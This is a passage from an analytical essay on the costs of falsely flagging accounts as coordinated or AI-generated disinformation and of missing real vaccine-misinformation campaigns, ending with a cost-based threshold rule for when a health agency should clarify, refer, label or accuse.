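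In 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning, a British government briefing named two Twitter accounts, and newspapers called them Russian bots. Both account holders then appeared on video. According to Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots*, government sources confirmed the accounts were not bots, but insisted they had only called them suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign. Both users had posted conspiracy theories. Ben Nimmo, an analyst who had suspected that a troll factory had created one of the accounts, told VOA that calling its owner a bot handed him "a propaganda win".

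Platforms can also make such mistakes, even though they have better records. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) describes Reddit users who lost their accounts during a search for Russian trolls, though not all of them had provable links to the Kremlin.

### What false alarms cost

Analysts' time is the easiest burden to calculate. If each account takes 15 minutes to check, one person needs about seven weeks to check the 1,158 accounts flagged at a 1% false positive rate, and about two years at a 16.6% rate. An automated, independent second check leaves only 178 accounts, which take just over a week.

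This repetitive work can also make analysts less accurate. At 16.6%, an analyst would see on average one campaign account in every 105. After clearing a hundred innocent accounts in a row, many people would start to skim and might miss the real one. EARS may have created a similar problem with topics, since it produced about 17 alerts a week for the UK alone.

False alarms also harm the people wrongly flagged, and they harm some groups more than others, as the uneven mistakes in the Telegram test showed. Some of these people may be victims of the campaign. In each run of the Telegram simulation where ordinary channels could see a reworded campaign, the detector flagged 64 to 66 innocent channels, 11 of which had repeated the campaign's claims. A ministry that accused such people would alienate those it most needs to reach.

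Genuine patients can also look coordinated because they do work together. Ammari (2026), in *Patient-Made Knowledge Networks*, studied 2.8 million tweets containing #LongCOVID. From May 2020, patients used Twitter to name and document their illness together before medical institutions recognised it. A detector looking for accounts that push the same hashtag and describe the same symptoms might well have flagged them. Calling these patients bots would have added to the disbelief they already faced, and might have delayed research into a real condition.

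If an agency uses AI-text detectors, differences in writing style can add to the unfairness. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports on a detector tested on about 60,000 posts, which flagged 1.9% of those from autism forums and 1.5% of those from general Reddit forums. When the researchers cut all the posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector dates from 2019, and the forums discuss different topics. *Style as a Confound* notes that comparisons between groups of writers can confuse style with subject matter. The gap is small for a single post, but it would matter more to someone whose posts an agency scanned every week.

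Lost trust may be the longest-lasting cost of a false alarm. If a ministry wrongly calls a patient a bot, the patient and their friends have good reason to doubt its next statement about vaccines. Opponents of vaccination can also truthfully cite the mistake.

### Whether answering a rumour spreads it

Many guides warn that a health agency may spread an obscure rumour by denying it. The *Vaccine Misinformation Field Guide* (2021), a UNICEF manual, recommends that staff monitor a low-risk rumour closely and consider "prebunking" (warning people in advance about misleading tactics). It recommends debunking specific rumours only when the risk is medium or high.

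Experiments suggest that the danger of corrections spreading misinformation is smaller than people once thought. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 participants, using little-known claims. In the first, participants saw only claims, only fact-checks, both, or neither. Each fact-check repeated a claim and marked it true or false. A week later, people who had seen only the fact-checks did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen nothing. The researchers had kept the fact-checks as bare as possible to make participants more likely to remember the claim and forget that it was false.

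The claims were trivia, such as what Scotland's national animal is. But *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that correcting vaccine myths backfires.

Corrections may still backfire when people distrust them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no backfire in two experiments. In a third, which used corrections people had reason to doubt, participants' written answers showed backfire but their ratings did not. A ministry that has lost people's trust may therefore do better to let a local doctor or religious leader answer. None of these experiments measured whether a ministry's denial leads newspapers to cover a rumour they would otherwise have ignored, so an obscure rumour can still be worth leaving alone.

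### What a missed campaign costs

In April 2019, staged videos from Pakistan showed boys lying motionless on hospital beds, supposedly after polio vaccination. The *Vaccine Misinformation Field Guide* reports that families took 25,000 children to hospital in Peshawar, and that the estimate rose to 45,000 by the end of the week. A mob of 500 burned a clinic, and two police officers and a health worker died. Five days after the misinformation began to spread, the authorities suspended polio campaigns, and two million children missed vaccination.

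The videos show how large the harm can be, but a better coordination detector might not have prevented it. Real parents, news organisations and political groups shared them, and the crisis was visible to everyone within a day. An agency needed to answer quickly and credibly, whoever had made the videos.

Confidence in vaccine safety in the Philippines fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018 amid a controversy over a dengue vaccine, according to the same guide. The controversy began when the manufacturer found that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. Political conflict and online conspiracy theories followed, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from false claims.

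Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of false claims, though only over a short period. Sahil Loomba and colleagues published a trial in 2021 in which seeing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share of people who said they would definitely accept one by about six percentage points in both the UK and the United States. Participants reported their intentions right after seeing the posts, and some may have been vaccinated anyway. The harm from a real campaign also depends on its reach, so two hundred accounts that talk mostly to each other may do almost none.

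### When to act

An agency can weigh the two kinds of error with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that it is right, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If it acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The agency should act when the probability that the campaign is real exceeds 50% if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, or 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad. M, the harm of a miss, includes only the harm that this response would prevent, so it is much smaller than the campaign's total harm.

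The costs in the table are illustrative, and another agency could reasonably choose different ones. Only the ratio of F to M within each row matters.

| Response | What has to be true | F | M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a clarification | A harmful false claim is reaching people | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Ask a platform to look | The flagged accounts belong to a campaign | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Label accounts as suspected fakes | The flagged accounts belong to a campaign | 3 | 1 | 75% |
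| Name a culprit | This particular operator ran the campaign | 19 | 1 | 95% |

An agency can issue a clarification without proof of AI authorship or coordination, because people need the same correction whoever wrote the rumour. It has to establish only that the claim is false or misleading and that people are encountering it. The field guide's risk table likewise rates a rumour by its reach, its likely spread, its threat to vaccination, the level of public trust and the agency's capacity to respond. The guide also suggests finding out who created a rumour and why, which can help with the wording of a reply, but the agency can publish the medical facts first.

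Fake accounts can still trick an agency into clarifying something that few people believe. F is low in the first row because this mistake uses up a day's work and draws some unnecessary attention. Checking search data and surveys first would reduce F further.

Asking a platform to look also requires fairly little evidence, because its investigators can clear an innocent account without the owner noticing. In the example, accounts flagged at a 1% false positive rate have a 14% chance of being true positives, which is enough to justify asking. At a 16.6% false positive rate, the chance is 1%, and the agency would be wasting the investigators' time and having them examine the records of about 16,600 innocent people. F is higher in countries where such requests are politically or legally contentious.

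Labels need much better evidence because other users see them. Even after an independent second check, precision is 72%, just short of the threshold, and 50 of the 178 labelled accounts would belong to innocent people. The agency should wait for the platform's answer. By then the agency will probably have published its clarification, so labels would add only modest protection.

To accuse a company of running a campaign, an agency must conclude both that the campaign exists and that the company ran it. If the agency is 90% sure that the campaign exists and 60% sure that, if it does, the company ran it, it is only 54% sure of the accusation. Payment records, login data or a confession could be enough to identify who ran a campaign, but DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, a guide to recognising Russian trolls, warns that hyper-partisan content alone is never enough.

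An emergency makes this rule easier to abuse. If officials decide that a missed campaign is ten times as harmful as usual, the threshold for labelling accounts drops from 75% to 23%. They could then label all 343 accounts that remained after the two overlapping checks, although 215 of them belong to innocent people. But F also rises in an emergency, when patients and doctors may be the first to notice a new symptom or side effect. The rule also adds up harms to different people, so a small benefit to millions can outweigh serious harm to a few patients.

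An agency can instead try to make mistakes less harmful. It could ask the platform to contact account holders privately, give them a week to reply and remove any wrong label within a day. If that cut F from 3 to 1, the threshold for labelling would fall to 50%, and the 72% from two independent checks would exceed it. The platform would still be writing to about 50 innocent people, so its message should ask a question rather than accuse them.
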